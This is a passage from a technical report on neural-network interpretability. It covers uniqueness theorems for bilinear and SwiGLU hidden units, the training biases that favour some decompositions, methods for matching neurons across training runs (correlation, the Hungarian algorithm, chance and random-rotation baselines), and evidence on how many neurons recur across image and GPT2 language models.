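| Block version of Kruskal's condition | $S$ | $d-2$ | 4,094 |
| General theorem, applied to product units | $S$ | about $d^2/6$ | 2.8 million |

For random weights, then, a bilinear layer of ordinary width has only one set of units that computes its function. This may not hold for trained networks, because training could drive the weights towards the exceptional set. Layer A is a simple member of that set, since any two squared units with non-parallel output vectors allow the same substitution. The theorems also assume that two layers compute exactly the same function, which never happens in two real runs.

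### Spare units, squared units and depth

A further requirement is that the layer have no more units than it needs. For any vector $v'$,

$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)\,p=(w\cdot x)(v'\cdot x)\,p+(w\cdot x)\big((v-v')\cdot x\big)\,p,$$

so a layer with one dead unit can put it to use and split another unit in infinitely many ways. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove the corresponding result for polynomial networks, in which each hidden unit raises a linear function of its input to a fixed power $r$. Adding a single hidden unit to any layer of such a network gives the same function infinitely many representations.

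Their paper is the closest that identifiability theory comes to bilinear networks, but at $r=2$ it treats only units with $w=v$. For two-layer networks, they prove that generic weights are unique if

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{2m-\min(d_{\text{out}},m)}{\min(m,d_{\text{in}})-1}.$$

With $r=2$ and equal input and output dimensions, this again allows up to $1.5d-1$ units, because the proof rests on Kruskal's theorem. They point out that stronger results on generic decompositions would raise the limit, and the version of Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti's theorem for squared units gives about $d^2/4$.

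Uniqueness conditions for general tensors also apply to squared units. According to *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013), one can ignore the symmetry. But the conditions then show only that no other set of squares gives the same function. In the running example of Usevich and colleagues, a network with three inputs, two squared units and two outputs, the units are unique in this sense if the output matrix is invertible and the two input vectors are not parallel. A bilinear layer can multiply two different functions, so it could still replace one of the squares with a difference of squares, as layer B does, which makes its units harder to identify.

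One might try to rewrite each product as a difference of two squares,

$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=\tfrac14\big((w+v)\cdot x\big)^2-\tfrac14\big((w-v)\cdot x\big)^2,$$

and apply the theorem to the resulting network with $2m$ squared units. This fails for the reason that defeated Kruskal's condition: the two squares share an output vector. The squares really are ambiguous here, even when the product isn't.

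Depth adds a complication of its own. Usevich and colleagues show that if every pair of successive layers meets a slightly stricter version of the two-layer condition, a generic deep polynomial network has only finitely many representations. Squaring suffices in networks whose layers never widen, provided the last layer has at least two outputs. They conjecture that "finitely many" can be replaced by "one" for generic weights, but give an example where it can't for particular weights. The two outputs are $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$ and $(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2$. One network starts with the units $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, adds and subtracts them, and squares the results. Another starts with $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$, from which it forms $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$. It squares both and subtracts the second square from the first to get the second output, because

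$$(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2-(2x_1x_2)^2=(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2 .$$

In both networks, each pair of successive layers is unique when taken alone. The two networks give the same output for every input, but their first-layer units lie at 45 degrees to each other. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even when their corresponding layers compute different ones.

### One output and the freedom to rotate

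Uniqueness fails most completely when a layer has a single output. The function is then one quadratic form, and the rotated squares mentioned earlier are the simplest example. For any angle $\theta$,

$$x_1^2+x_2^2=(x_1\cos\theta+x_2\sin\theta)^2+(-x_1\sin\theta+x_2\cos\theta)^2 .$$

Squares aren't even necessary, since $x_1(x_1+ax_2)+x_2(x_2-ax_1)$ gives the same result for any number $a$.

It is tempting to think that unequal coefficients would settle the matter, because a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of perpendicular eigenvectors, up to sign. The eigenvectors of $2x_1^2+x_2^2$ are indeed the two axes. But hidden units do not have to be perpendicular, and

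$$2x_1^2+x_2^2=\left(x_1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}x_2\right)^2+\left(x_1-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}x_2\right)^2 .$$

The interaction matrix determines its eigenvectors without determining the units that the layer uses to build it.

More outputs remove this freedom only to the extent that they use the units differently. Suppose the outputs are $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $0.01\,x_2^2$. Two squares at 45 degrees can still produce the first output exactly, and they can approximate the second by $0.005(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, with an error of at most 0.005 for inputs of length one. Training would therefore have little tendency to favor $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ over the rotated pair, even though the exact theorem for squares implies that only the unrotated pair can produce both outputs exactly.

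### What training selects

When many sets of units give the same function, training may still favour some of them. Two effects are simple enough to derive.

The first concerns the lengths of a unit's three vectors. Multiplying $w$ by $e^s$ and $v$ by $e^{-s}$ leaves the loss $L$ unchanged, so the derivative of $L$ with respect to $s$ is zero:

$$w\cdot\nabla_wL-v\cdot\nabla_vL=0 .$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $\frac{dw}{dt}=-\nabla_wL$. The squared length of $w$ therefore changes at the rate $-2\,w\cdot\nabla_wL$, and that of $v$ at the rate $-2\,v\cdot\nabla_vL$. These are equal, so

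$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\|w\|^2-\|v\|^2\right)=0,$$

and the same argument applies to $p$. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, prove this for tensor decompositions with any number of factors. If all three vectors start out tiny, their lengths stay nearly equal throughout training. An L2 penalty, which adds $\tfrac\lambda2$ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, also removes differences that were there at the start. Each difference of squared lengths then shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

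The second effect is the cost of a unit under that penalty. Call $s=\|w\|\,\|v\|\,\|p\|$ the unit's strength, which no rescaling can change. The arithmetic mean of three positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so

$$\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2+\|p\|^2\ \ge\ 3s^{2/3},$$

with equality when the three lengths are the same. After rescaling each unit as cheaply as possible, the layer's total penalty is proportional to the sum of $3s_i^{2/3}$ over its units. Because the exponent is below one, a few strong units cost less than many weak ones. Splitting a unit of strength 1 into two identical halves raises the cost from 3 to about 3.78, so the penalty discourages the spare copies that would otherwise destroy uniqueness.

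The costs of the quadratic examples are original calculations from this formula, not published results. For a single output, a squared unit $(a\cdot x)^2$ has strength $\|a\|^2$.

| Function | Units | Strengths | Lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1^2+x_2^2$ | $2x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ (eigenvectors) | 2 and 1 | $3(2^{2/3}+1)\approx7.76$ |
| $2x_1^2+x_2^2$ | $\left(x_1\pm x_2/\sqrt2\right)^2$ | 1.5 and 1.5 | $6\cdot1.5^{2/3}\approx7.86$ |
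| $x_1^2+x_2^2$ | squares along any perpendicular axes | 1 and 1 | $6$ |
| $x_1^2-x_2^2$ | $x_1^2$ and $-x_2^2$ (eigenvectors) | 1 and 1 | $6$ |
| $x_1^2-x_2^2$ | $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$ | 2 | $3\cdot2^{2/3}\approx4.76$ |

For $2x_1^2+x_2^2$, the penalty favours the eigenvectors by only about 1.3%. The strengths of any positive squares that add up to this function sum to 3, and the exponent makes the penalty lowest for the most uneven split, which is 2 and 1. Allowing negative squares or products of different functions doesn't lower it further. The pull towards the eigenvectors is weak, and it is zero at the equal-size pair, which has the highest penalty of any pair of squares. When the eigenvalues are equal, the penalty is the same for every rotation, so two runs could settle at different angles and never be drawn together.

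The last two rows show that weight decay does not favour eigenvectors in general. If two eigenvalues have opposite signs, one product unit always has a smaller weight penalty than two squares. Pearce and colleagues found both positive and negative eigenvalues of notable size in their digit classifiers. In such a layer, the penalty can favour units whose two input vectors are a sum and a difference of scaled eigenvectors. A search for units that match single eigenvectors would miss these units.

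Regularisation changes what small bilinear networks learn. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained digit classifiers with and without weight decay and random noise added to each layer's inputs. Networks trained with both were as accurate as networks trained with neither, but had much cleaner eigenvectors. The eigenvectors of the unregularised networks were noisy and had large values near the edge of the image, where pixels are rarely on. This is evidence that regularisation selects among equally accurate networks, but not that it selects among the sets of hidden units that compute one fixed function. The eigenvectors come from the interaction matrix, so the networks' functions must have differed, if only on inputs unlike the training images.

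### Low-rank bias and its limits

Gradient flow from small initial weights has a further tendency, towards using few units. When a unit's three vectors have equal length, Razin and colleagues show that its strength obeys

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=3\gamma\,s^{4/3},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how well the unit's direction agrees with the change that would reduce the loss fastest. A unit with a thousandth of another's strength grows, in proportion to its size, at a tenth of the rate for the same $\gamma$. Most units therefore stay near zero while a few take off, one after another. For one loss function, and under technical conditions, they prove that sufficiently small initial weights keep the whole tensor close to rank one for as long as desired. Their growth law holds for any smooth loss that depends on the tensor, which includes the loss of a network with a single bilinear layer.

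Experiments agree with the theory in simple settings. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) describes tests that used gradient descent to fill in the missing entries of a low-rank tensor. The solutions tended to have low rank even when the model had enough terms to express any tensor, and this tendency was stronger with smaller initial weights. Razin and colleagues also fitted two standard sets of small images with predictors of very low tensor rank, far below what random data required.

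A low-rank bias can help matching by leaving a layer with fewer active units, which makes it more likely that one of the narrower uniqueness theorems applies. But the bias does not favor one solution over another of equal rank, such as the rotated pairs for $x_1^2+x_2^2$, which all have two units.

These predictions are less reliable for networks trained in the usual way. For a long time, rigorous results covered only gradient flow or "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. *Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent* (Karnik, Veselovska and colleagues, 2024) gives the first such result for gradient descent with ordinary steps, but it applies to tubal rank, which is based on a different kind of tensor product and doesn't count hidden units.

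This analysis applies less directly to language models, because developers usually train them with AdamW. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so the step is no longer the gradient itself, and the proof that differences of squared lengths stay constant breaks down. Small gradients also slow weak units much less, since AdamW turns those gradients into steps of normal size. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, shrinking every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. That still favours small weights, but it is not the same as minimising the loss plus an L2 penalty, so $3s^{2/3}$ is at best a rough guide to the penalty on a unit. Scaling each coordinate separately might even break a tie between rotations, as it may do in the residual stream.

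The length of training also matters. Even with plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1 would leave about 55% of the initial differences in squared length after 10,000 steps, and about 0.25% after 100,000. The preference for eigenvectors in $2x_1^2+x_2^2$ is a small difference between two penalties, so it would probably take even longer to appear.

### Adding a gate nonlinearity

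In a SwiGLU layer, the ambiguity of the quadratic examples disappears, at least in principle. Near zero,

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\tfrac12z+\tfrac14z^2-\tfrac1{48}z^4+\cdots,$$

so a unit contributes

$$\tfrac12(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)\,p+\tfrac14(w\cdot x)^2(v\cdot x)\,p+\cdots .$$

The quadratic part is a bilinear layer with the same vectors, scaled by one half. The cubic part contains $w$ twice and $v$ once, so $w$ and $v$ can't be swapped. The cubic part also rules out the rotation. If two units compute $\mathrm{SiLU}(x_1)\,x_1$ and $\mathrm{SiLU}(x_2)\,x_2$, their sum at the input $(1,0)$ is about 0.73, and rotating both units by 45 degrees changes it to about 0.67. The bilinear versions sum to 1 both before and after the rotation. This fits the uniqueness condition of Usevich and colleagues for a single output, which requires a power of at least three.

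None of the theorems above covers SwiGLU itself, and a SwiGLU layer's function does not always determine its hidden units. The pair of units with opposite gate vectors in the previous section adds up to a bilinear unit, so it has the same freedom as one. How firmly the gate fixes the units also depends on how much its curvature affects the layer's output on the inputs. If all gate inputs stay close to zero, the cubic terms are small and the layer is almost bilinear. On inputs where the gates are strongly positive, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is close to $z$ and the active units again behave like bilinear ones. In either case, two runs could use rather different units with little increase in loss.

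The gate also changes what training conserves. In a SwiGLU unit, only the value and output vectors can be rescaled against each other without changing the unit's function, so gradient flow keeps $\|v\|^2-\|p\|^2$ constant, but no such law applies to the length of the gate vector. The smallest L2 penalty for a unit becomes $\|w\|^2+2\|v\|\,\|p\|$. Splitting a unit into two with the same gate vector still increases the penalty, because it counts that vector twice. ReGLU allows positive rescaling of all three vectors, so it keeps the bilinear layer's balance law and its minimum penalty of $3s^{2/3}$.

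## Scoring pairs of units and assigning partners

To match units by their activations, the investigator runs both networks on the same inputs and correlates each hidden unit of a layer in the first network, A, with each unit of the same layer in the second, B. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of unit $i$ in A and unit $j$ in B, the between-network correlation is

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(a_i-\bar a_i)(b_j-\bar b_j)\big]}{s(a_i)\,s(b_j)},$$

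where $\bar a_i$ and $s(a_i)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $a_i$ over the inputs. Two layers of 4,096 units give a matrix of about 17 million correlations. In a convolutional layer, which applies each filter at every position of an image, researchers usually count a whole filter, or channel, as one unit. They can then pool its activations over all positions, as Li and colleagues did, or read only the central one.

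### Semi-matching and one-to-one matching

There are two basic ways to choose partners from this matrix. Semi-matching pairs each unit of A with the unit of B that has the highest correlation in its row, so several units can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses every unit of B exactly once and maximises the sum of the chosen correlations. A small example shows the difference:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
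|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Semi-matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, pairs A3 with B3 and leaves B2 unused. The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.05. Repeatedly taking the largest entry among the unmatched units gives the diagonal instead, for a total of 1.6. The best matching has a higher total because moving A1 to its second-best partner lowers the score by only 0.1, whereas moving A2 would lower it by 0.55.

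Finding the permutation $\pi$ that maximises $\sum_i C_{i,\pi(i)}$ is the linear assignment problem. A real layer has too many permutations to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in time that grows roughly as $N^3$ for $N$ units. It keeps a number $r_i$ for each row and a number $q_j$ for each column, such that $r_i+q_j\ge C_{ij}$ for every pair. A matching uses each row and column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of these numbers. If a matching uses only pairs for which $r_i+q_j=C_{ij}$, its total equals that sum, so it must be optimal.

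In the example, the algorithm can start with the row maxima, $r=(0.9,\,0.85,\,0.4)$, and $q=(0,0,0)$. Equality holds only for A1–B1, A2–B1 and A3–B3, which leaves no partner for one of the first two rows. Lowering $r_1$ and $r_2$ by 0.1 and raising $q_1$ by 0.1 is the smallest change that creates a new equality, at A1–B2. The best matching is now available, and the numbers sum to $0.8+0.75+0.4+0.1=2.05$, which proves that no other matching does better. (Li and colleagues name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for this step, but in its original form that algorithm maximises the number of pairs and ignores their weights.)

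The sum of correlations under semi-matching is never lower than under one-to-one matching, because semi-matching has fewer constraints. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) notes that starting from the other network gives different pairs. In the example, B1 and B2 would then both choose A1. A one-to-one matching only reorders B's units, but the paper also notes that a copy of B rebuilt from a semi-matching may omit some units and repeat others, so it may not compute what B computes.

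Semi-matching also tends to give higher scores to wide layers because they offer more candidates. *Soft Matching Distance* gives an example in which two layers of three units are uncorrelated with each other, yet both have a semi-matching score of 1 with a layer of six units. The paper's own score accommodates unequal widths by letting a unit divide its weight among several partners, and it gives 0.5 for both comparisons. When the layers have equal width, it reduces to one-to-one matching.

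One-to-one matching has the opposite fault. *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) found that it left between 25% and 50% of units without their most correlated partner in ResNet20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100 photographs. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. In the example, this rule keeps A1–B1 and A3–B3 and leaves out A2 and B2, although the best one-to-one matching does not contain A1–B1. An investigator who wants a list of reliable counterparts might prefer the stricter rule, but reordering a whole layer requires a complete matching.

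A complete matching also pairs units that have no counterpart, and these pairs can distort the score of the whole layer. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, simulated this with a reference layer of 100 units and two candidate layers. The first candidate contained all 100 reference units plus 60 units of pure noise, and the second contained 100 units, of which only 80 matched the reference. Forcing every unit into the matching gave the first candidate a lower score (0.339) than the second (0.415), which is the wrong order because the first contained every reference unit. A partial matching, which may leave some units unpaired, corrected the order, with scores of 0.715 and 0.645.

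To decide how many units to leave out, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla vary the fraction and choose the point where the cost curve bends most sharply. In two ResNet-18 networks trained from different starting weights, partial matching ranked the units almost as well as a much slower method that removes one unit at a time and solves the whole problem again. Discarding the weakest pairs after a complete matching is simpler, but it ranked the units poorly.

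### Which score to use

Correlation ignores how strongly a unit activates overall, which can differ a lot between runs. In the second layer of Li and colleagues' networks, the most active unit for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27. A raw distance between activations would treat these as poor matches. If we first centre each unit's activations and scale them to length one, the squared distance is $2-2C_{ij}$, so minimising it gives the same matching as maximising correlation.

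When the architecture permits sign flips, the absolute value of the correlation is the right score. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm this way to match dimensions up to order and sign. For ReLU units, a negative correlation is not a match, so taking absolute values would only add false candidates.

Mutual information measures how much one unit's activation reveals about the other's, including nonlinear relationships. Li and colleagues estimated it from histograms of 60,000 randomly chosen activations. They concluded that correlation was adequate, after finding that seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer were the same under both measures. Mutual information is too lenient for some purposes because it gives a unit's negative the same score as an exact copy, even where the architecture permits no sign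 flip.

The cosine between two units' weight vectors does not depend on a sample of inputs and can include their output vectors, but in a transformer it requires first estimating the rotation between the two networks' residual streams.

### Gate, value or product

A gated unit can be scored on three signals: the gate $w\cdot x$, the value $v\cdot x$, and the hidden activation, which is their product after the nonlinearity is applied to the gate. The hidden activation is the best basis for assigning partners because it is the only signal the rest of the network receives. In a bilinear layer, it is also the same regardless of the order of the two branches.

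However, correlations between products tend to be lower than correlations between branches. The size of the effect is easy to derive for an idealised case, although trained networks will not satisfy the assumptions exactly. Suppose that two bilinear units have branches $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$, and that all four are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Writing $\rho$ for the correlation between two branches, we get

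$$\mathrm{corr}(ab,\,a'b')=\frac{\rho_{aa'}\rho_{bb'}+\rho_{ab'}\rho_{ba'}}{\sqrt{(1+\rho_{ab}^2)(1+\rho_{a'b'}^2)}} .$$

The second term in the numerator accounts for units whose branches are swapped. If each branch correlates only with its counterpart, the formula reduces to $\rho_{aa'}\rho_{bb'}$. Branch correlations of 0.8 then give a product correlation of 0.64, and a product correlation of 0.5 requires a correlation of about 0.71 on each branch. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore stricter for a bilinear layer than for an ordinary one.

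SwiGLU adds an asymmetry. Let $g$ and $g'$ be the gates of two units after SiLU, and suppose that the value branches have mean zero and are independent of the gates. The correlation between the products is then

$$\rho_{\text{value}}\cdot\frac{\mathbb E[gg']}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[g^2]\,\mathbb E[g'^2]}} .$$

SiLU's output is positive on average for such gates, so the second factor is above zero even when the gates are unrelated. This factor is about 0.12 if the gate inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and it approaches $1/\pi\approx0.32$ as the inputs grow and SiLU comes to resemble ReLU. Two units with the same value vector and unrelated gates therefore have some product correlation. Two units with the same gate and unrelated value vectors have none, so a search that uses only the product would miss them.

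A reasonable procedure for SwiGLU is to assign partners by the absolute correlation of the products and then report the gate and value correlations of each chosen pair. The gate correlation should be positive, because no symmetry flips the gate's sign. The value correlation may have either sign, but in a true match it should have the same sign as the product correlation.

### How good a match chance can produce

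The best partner is the largest of many correlations, and the largest of many random numbers can be impressive. Over $n$ independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. The probability that a normal variable exceeds $t$ standard deviations falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$, so among $N$ candidates about one will exceed $t$ when $Ne^{-t^2/2}=1$. Solving for $t$ gives the chance level of a best match:

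$$C_{\text{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}} .$$

| Candidates $N$ | $n=100$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 98,304 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The approximation is about a tenth too high at 4,096 candidates, which makes it conservative. With absolute correlations, $2N$ replaces $N$, but this barely matters because the number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. The number of inputs matters far more. With a hundred inputs, a best correlation of 0.4 is not evidence of a match.

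The $n$ in the formula counts independent samples, but neighbouring words in a text or positions in an image are not independent. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) addresses this problem when comparing features of multimodal models over 13,383 short segments of the television series *Friends*. It shifts all of one model's activations in time by the same amount and solves the assignment again, repeating this for many different shifts. Each shifted series keeps its pattern over time but no longer lines up with the other model's activations, so the resulting scores show what chance can produce.

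Rarely active units can appear related by chance. If two units each respond equally strongly to four inputs and are silent on the rest, a single shared input gives them a correlation of about 0.25, however large the sample. One safeguard is to choose partners on one part of the data and measure their correlation on another. The measured correlations of unrelated pairs then average zero, regardless of the number of candidates.

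### The random-rotation baseline

A correlation above chance shows that two layers share information, but not that they share units. If both layers represent brightness, for example, many directions in one will correlate with many directions in the other. The random-rotation baseline tests whether the unit axes match better than arbitrary axes would. The investigator applies a random rotation to one network's activations, treats the rotated coordinates as units, and repeats the search for partners.

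Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, build this into a score for single units. They multiply the activations of a layer by a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and define the excess correlation of unit $i$ as

$$\varrho_i=\frac1{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j\rho^{\,m}_{ij}-\max_j\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\right),$$

where $M$ is the set of other networks, $\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the correlation with unit $j$ of network $m$, and $\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the correlation with its $j$-th rotated coordinate. The results for language models belong to the next section.

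We can estimate the expected rotated score by supposing that two layers have identical units and that the layer's variance is split equally among $D$ uncorrelated directions. A random axis then has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt D$ in absolute value with any given unit, and the best of $N$ axes reaches roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N/D}$. For 4,096 units, this maximum is 0.06 with 4,096 directions and 0.41 with 100, and more data will not reduce it. A raw correlation of 0.4 can therefore be strong evidence of a shared unit when there are 4,096 directions, but it is no evidence when there are 100.

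The baseline is less reliable for sparse units. A rotated coordinate mixes many units, so its distribution is often close to Gaussian, and a Gaussian variable cannot correlate strongly with a rare event. For example, a binary unit that is on for 1% of inputs can have a correlation of at most 0.27 with a Gaussian coordinate. Part of a sparse unit's excess correlation over the baseline may come from this difference in distribution shape, so a small excess is weaker evidence for a sparse unit than for one that is often active.

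### The experiment of Li and colleagues

The founding experiment used four networks based on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Li and colleagues trained each network from a different random initialisation on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The networks reached almost identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then recorded activations over the whole validation set and, for units in the five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), looked for partners in the same layer of the other networks.

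They also tested whether a few units together could replace a missing partner. They trained a linear layer to predict each unit of one network from the units of the other, with an L1 penalty, which pushes small weights to exactly zero.

| Layer | Units | Units without a partner above 0.5 | Prediction loss, no penalty | Lowest prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 |
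| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

Individual units match most clearly in the first layer. The best pairs there had correlations near 1, and semi-matching and one-to-one matching chose the same partner for most units. The worst-matched units had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their best partner. In conv4, hardly any unit had a good counterpart. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences. Even if each of the 50,000 validation images counted as only one independent sample, the best of 384 candidates would reach a correlation of only about 0.015 by chance. However, the experiment did not include a random-rotation baseline, so we can't tell how much of a moderate correlation is specific to individual units.

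The sparse predictors worked well in the first two layers. In conv1, an average of 4.7 units was enough to predict each target unit, with a loss of 0.235. In conv2, the average was 2.5 units, with a loss of about 0.39. The smaller number for conv2 does not mean closer agreement, because the penalty was weaker and the predictions were considerably worse. Li and colleagues concluded that these layers use a mixture of codes, in which a single unit represents some features and a small group of units represents others.

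When conv1 units were clustered by these prediction weights, most of the first pairs to form contained one unit from each network. Slightly larger clusters contained several units from each network, for example four from each, and the two networks' units spanned similar subspaces.

In conv3 to conv5, the predictors performed poorly even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues did not know whether the features really differed or the predictors had failed to train. Their losses suggest that failed training is at least part of the explanation. With the strongest penalty, the loss was close to 0.5 in every layer, roughly what predicting each unit's average would give. In conv5 that loss was 0.477, lower than the 0.484 of the predictor with no penalty. The unpenalised predictor could have used the same weights, so it had probably not reached its optimum. The poor predictions are therefore weak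 evidence that the deeper layers lack shared subspaces.

### Uneven groups and mixed features

A unit can lack a partner even when both networks have learned the same features. The simplest cause is that one network has more units for a feature than the other, as in the earlier example of six face units in one and five in the other. A one-to-one matching then pairs the sixth unit with one that is almost unrelated to it. Li and colleagues found that four conv2 units in one network and three in another responded to green objects. They suggested this kind of difference in number as a reason why the one-to-one partner was often much worse where the two methods disagreed.

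Correlations can also be low because units mix several features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate the effect for uncorrelated features of equal variance. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and a unit in the other responds equally to $n$ features including that one, their correlation is $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four. If both networks mix features in pairs but pair them differently, say (1,2) and (3,4) in one and (2,3) and (4,5) in the other, each unit shares one of its two features with its best partner, and the correlation is again 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, an investigator could therefore classify most of a layer as unmatched even though every feature is present in both networks.

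Longon and colleagues checked that this happens in small networks that compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 units. They trained pairs of these networks from different initial weights and compared how each pair distributed its shared features among the units. For nearly every unit, the best match scored below 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to separate the features, and matched the autoencoder's features instead of the units. The score rose sharply in the networks with 16 and 32 units, reaching nearly 1 in those with 32. It fell in the networks with 8 units, perhaps because those pairs had few features in common.

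The results for full-sized image networks are less consistent. Separating features raised the score in a deep layer of ResNet50 but lowered it in an intermediate one. In a vision transformer it raised the score in both layers tested, although those scores were computed on the MLP's output, not its hidden units. The true features of these networks are unknown, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders might be constructing new features instead of recovering existing ones.

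### Later tests on image networks

Later experiments added the rotation baseline that Li and colleagues lacked. *Soft Matching Distance* describes a version that rotates one network's axes in small steps, from no rotation to a full random rotation. For ResNet20 networks trained from different initial weights, the score was highest in the original axes and fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. The same happened between ResNet20 and VGG16, a different architecture, and between networks trained on different image sets.

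In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) repeated the comparison on larger networks trained on ImageNet. They used the central position of each channel and averaged the scores over five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the lowest and highest average correlation among each network's convolutional layers, after one-to-one matching between two runs.

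| Network | Original axes | One run's axes rotated |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

Rotation almost always lowered the score, and the score in the original axes generally fell with depth, much as Li and colleagues found from conv1 to conv4. The effect of rotation was under 3% in one layer of ResNet50, but in one layer of ResNet18 the original axes scored about three times as high as the rotated ones. Some layers scored high even after rotation, as expected from the estimate above if a few directions carry most of the variance. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla interpret the results as a strong one-to-one correspondence between neurons. That seems fair for the highest-scoring layers, but too strong for layers where the average correlation is 0.2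 or 0.3.

In a ResNet50 trained without labels, the effect was similar but smaller: rotation reduced the average score by about 15%. In vision transformers, rotation made no detectable difference. However, that test used the class token, a vector that collects information about the whole image. Its coordinates at each layer are presumably those of the residual stream, so we cannot infer from this result whether the hidden units of the transformer's MLPs recur.

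Kapoor, Williams and Khosla generated the images that most strongly activate particular units. They found that these images were similar for well-matched units and different for unmatched ones.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the earlier literature, most of it on vision models, as mixed. By their account, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared groups of units by the subspaces their activations span and found very low similarity between initialisations, while Brown and colleagues found that networks do not converge to a unique basis. The rotation tests are consistent with the lack of a unique basis. If the average matched correlation in a layer is 0.3 in the original axes and 0.2 after rotation, the two runs' axes are related, but most units still have no close counterpart.

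## How many single neurons recur across language models

Gurnee and colleagues made the most direct count of recurring neurons in language models. They studied five copies of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium, then repeated the experiment with Pythia-160M, a similar small model. Within each set, the models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random seed. The researchers chose these conditions to make agreement more likely, so their result is a rough upper bound for models that differ in more than their seed.

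They ran every model on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four, searching all layers. They then subtracted the best correlation with a randomly rotated layer, as described in the previous section, and averaged the excess over the four models. They call a neuron universal if its average excess correlation is above 0.5.

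| Model | Hidden units | Universal | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,250 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

For GPT2-medium, the paper also gives an exact count of 1,253, which is closer to 1.27%. Sampling noise barely affects these figures. Even if only one token in a thousand counted as an independent sample, the highest correlation among 98,304 unrelated candidates would be only about 0.015.

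A neuron's best partner is usually at a similar depth in the other model. Neurons that have a good partner in one seed also tend to have one in the others. For the average neuron in GPT2-medium, the best correlation was only 0.049 higher in the most similar seed than in the least similar one. For universal neurons, the gap was 0.105.

### What universal neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token by whether it has some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the neuron's variance the label explains:

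$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)} .$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is 1 for tokens with the property and 0 for the rest, and $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens that have it. The score is 1 if the neuron takes one fixed value on tokens with the property and another on all other tokens.

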